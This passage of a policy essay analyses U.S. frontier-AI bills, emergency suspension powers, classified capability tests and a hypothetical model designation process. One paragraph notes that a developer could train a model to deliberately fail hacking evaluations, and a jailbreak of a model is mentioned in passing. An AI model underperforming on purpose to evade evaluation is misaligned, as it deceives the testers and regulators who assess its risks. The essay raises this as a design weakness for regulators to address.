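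Under the FRONTIER Act, most duties depend on a company's size. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Larkspur would probably be too small for these requirements, even if Heron passed 10^26 operations.

The bill's emergency powers are closer to what happened in June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would have to state its basis and what would end it. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would need a full written finding, and a new one every 90 days.

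The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks, so it could have begun and ended under a preliminary order. Until the Secretary issued a final order, Anthropic could have gone to court only to argue that the law itself was unconstitutional. But it would have received written reasons on the first day and an answer within 14 days to any request to lift the order.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to prove the case and hand over "all information" behind the order. The bill makes no exception to this requirement for classified evidence, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. If a score from the NSA's test were part of the case, officials would probably argue that secrecy law still applied. If they succeeded, the developer would again have to answer evidence it couldn't see.

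Another clause makes these emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of Lutnick's letter if he cited such a risk, but might not if he cited a smaller one or, as in June, gave no reason. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, and many serious attacks would fall below that level. The Center for American Progress wants to close this gap by requiring disclosure and access to the courts whichever legal power officials use. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can do that only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

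An increase in the FRONTIER Act's threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication, and officials could not lower the threshold. If a new training method produced an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a stricter 2025 bill, under which any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

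The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold depends on cloud prices, so a system that cost $150 million to train would no longer be covered once those prices had halved, even if the system itself had not changed. The bill also would not have applied to Fable 5 in June, because a jailbreak found by researchers is not one of the incidents it lists.

Neither text mentions the NSA's test. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a company could look up whether it was a "frontier developer" under the statute but still not know whether its model was a "covered frontier model" under Trump's order. Only De Mooy's proposal would make public what leads to designation.

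### Heron under a split system

Suppose the government published a list of hacking abilities that lead to designation, including taking over a whole network. The rule would cover any model that took full control of a simulated company network in at least five of ten attempts, with its filters off and a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The test networks would stay classified. Officials would have 30 days from receiving a model to decide, and would have to give written reasons for designating it. If they missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. A judge could read any blacked-out parts of the written reasons.

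Larkspur could now build its own networks and test Heron under the published conditions. If Heron succeeded in 30% of attempts, and the NSA's networks were equally hard, it would have about a 15% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten attempts. If the NSA's networks were somewhat easier, and Heron's true success rate on them was 45%, the chance would be about 50%. Larkspur would still be uncertain about how hard the NSA's networks were and how Heron would happen to perform in those ten attempts.

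Larkspur hands over Heron on 5 January. On 20 January officials write that Heron is covered because it succeeded six times. They black out the layout of the network and the route Heron took, but leave the settings visible. Larkspur sees that the testers allowed 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the published budget, and asks for a new test. Heron succeeds three times in the new test, so officials drop the designation, and all twelve customers get the model on 10 February as planned. Under the present order, Larkspur waited until 24 February and lost three of those customers.

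If officials had refused the new test, a judge could have compared the two budgets without knowing anything about hacking. Publishing the conditions lets a court settle some technical disputes. A judge would still struggle to find a bug in the simulated network, so the court would need an expert with a security clearance.

An adversary would learn little from the published rule without the test networks, since AISI already publishes conditions and results for similar tests. The written reasons would be more useful to a spy because they would identify a model worth stealing. If officials sent detailed reasons to many developers, the reasons might also reveal enough about the networks to train a model on them. The government would have to keep the reasons confidential and replace its networks regularly.

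### Where the design could fail

A list of abilities will have gaps. A model might be very good at finding unknown flaws but poor at taking over networks, and narrowly miss every published condition. Officials would want to add a clause covering any model of "comparable danger". Developers with models near the threshold would then be almost as uncertain as they are now. Officials could limit this problem by requiring a fuller written explanation and automatic review by a judge each time they used the clause.

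Publishing the conditions also makes it easier to train a model to fail the tests. Larkspur could not practise on the NSA's networks, but it could teach Heron to give up whenever it seemed to be attacking a company network. Testers would have to look for this, and they could not publish all their methods.

Allowing retests creates a smaller problem. A model with a true success rate of 60% gets fewer than five successes about 17% of the time. If its developer could demand a second test without giving a reason, and needed only one result below five, the chance would rise to about 31%. Larkspur should therefore get a retest only when it can point to an error.

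The deadline is the riskiest part. If four companies submitted models in the same fortnight, officials might run out of time and let a dangerous one through, or start restricting models to be safe. Allowing release by default when the deadline passes makes most sense for closed models, because officials could still use an emergency power the next day. The release of an open-weight model can't be reversed, so such models might need a longer review or a different default.

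A deadline also gives little protection if another agency can ignore it. Larkspur could launch on day 31 and receive an export-control letter the same day, unless Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause and wrote it broadly enough to prevent this. Officials could also redact everything useful in the written reasons. They withheld all 60 pages that Protect Democracy requested, so a judge would need the power to make them restore parts of the text.

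### Too slow, too vague or too strong

Critics of legislation can point out that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Even a bill that passes might take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

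But the White House could do most of what De Mooy and Liu want without Congress. It could publish a screen, a deadline and criteria for partners tomorrow. It can move quickly: Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. However, officials could withdraw the published rules just as quickly, and an executive order can't bind the next president.

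The complaint about vagueness applies to some of the proposals. The order's existing public category, "advanced cyber capabilities", is too general to help anyone plan, and splitting it into five or six equally general categories would not help much more. The EU's broader criteria for systemic risk have the same weakness. A category becomes useful when it comes with test conditions and a pass mark, as in the Heron example, but officials are likely to resist publishing those.

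Others object that a formal system could turn into compulsory licensing. Kristian Stout of ICLE feared that even the present voluntary review might later slow the release of defensive tools or draw companies into surveillance. The bills give him some reason for concern. The FRONTIER Act would bar large developers from operating a frontier model unless they filed a yearly disclosure statement and paid a fee. That is registration rather than permission, but Congress could later add conditions. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before any advanced model's release.

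Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, keeping the system informal has not prevented licensing, and the practical choice is whether developers can read the conditions. Stout could answer that an informal practice is easier to abandon than a statute with its own regulator and budget. That is probably true, although the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would at least expire after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary justified them again.
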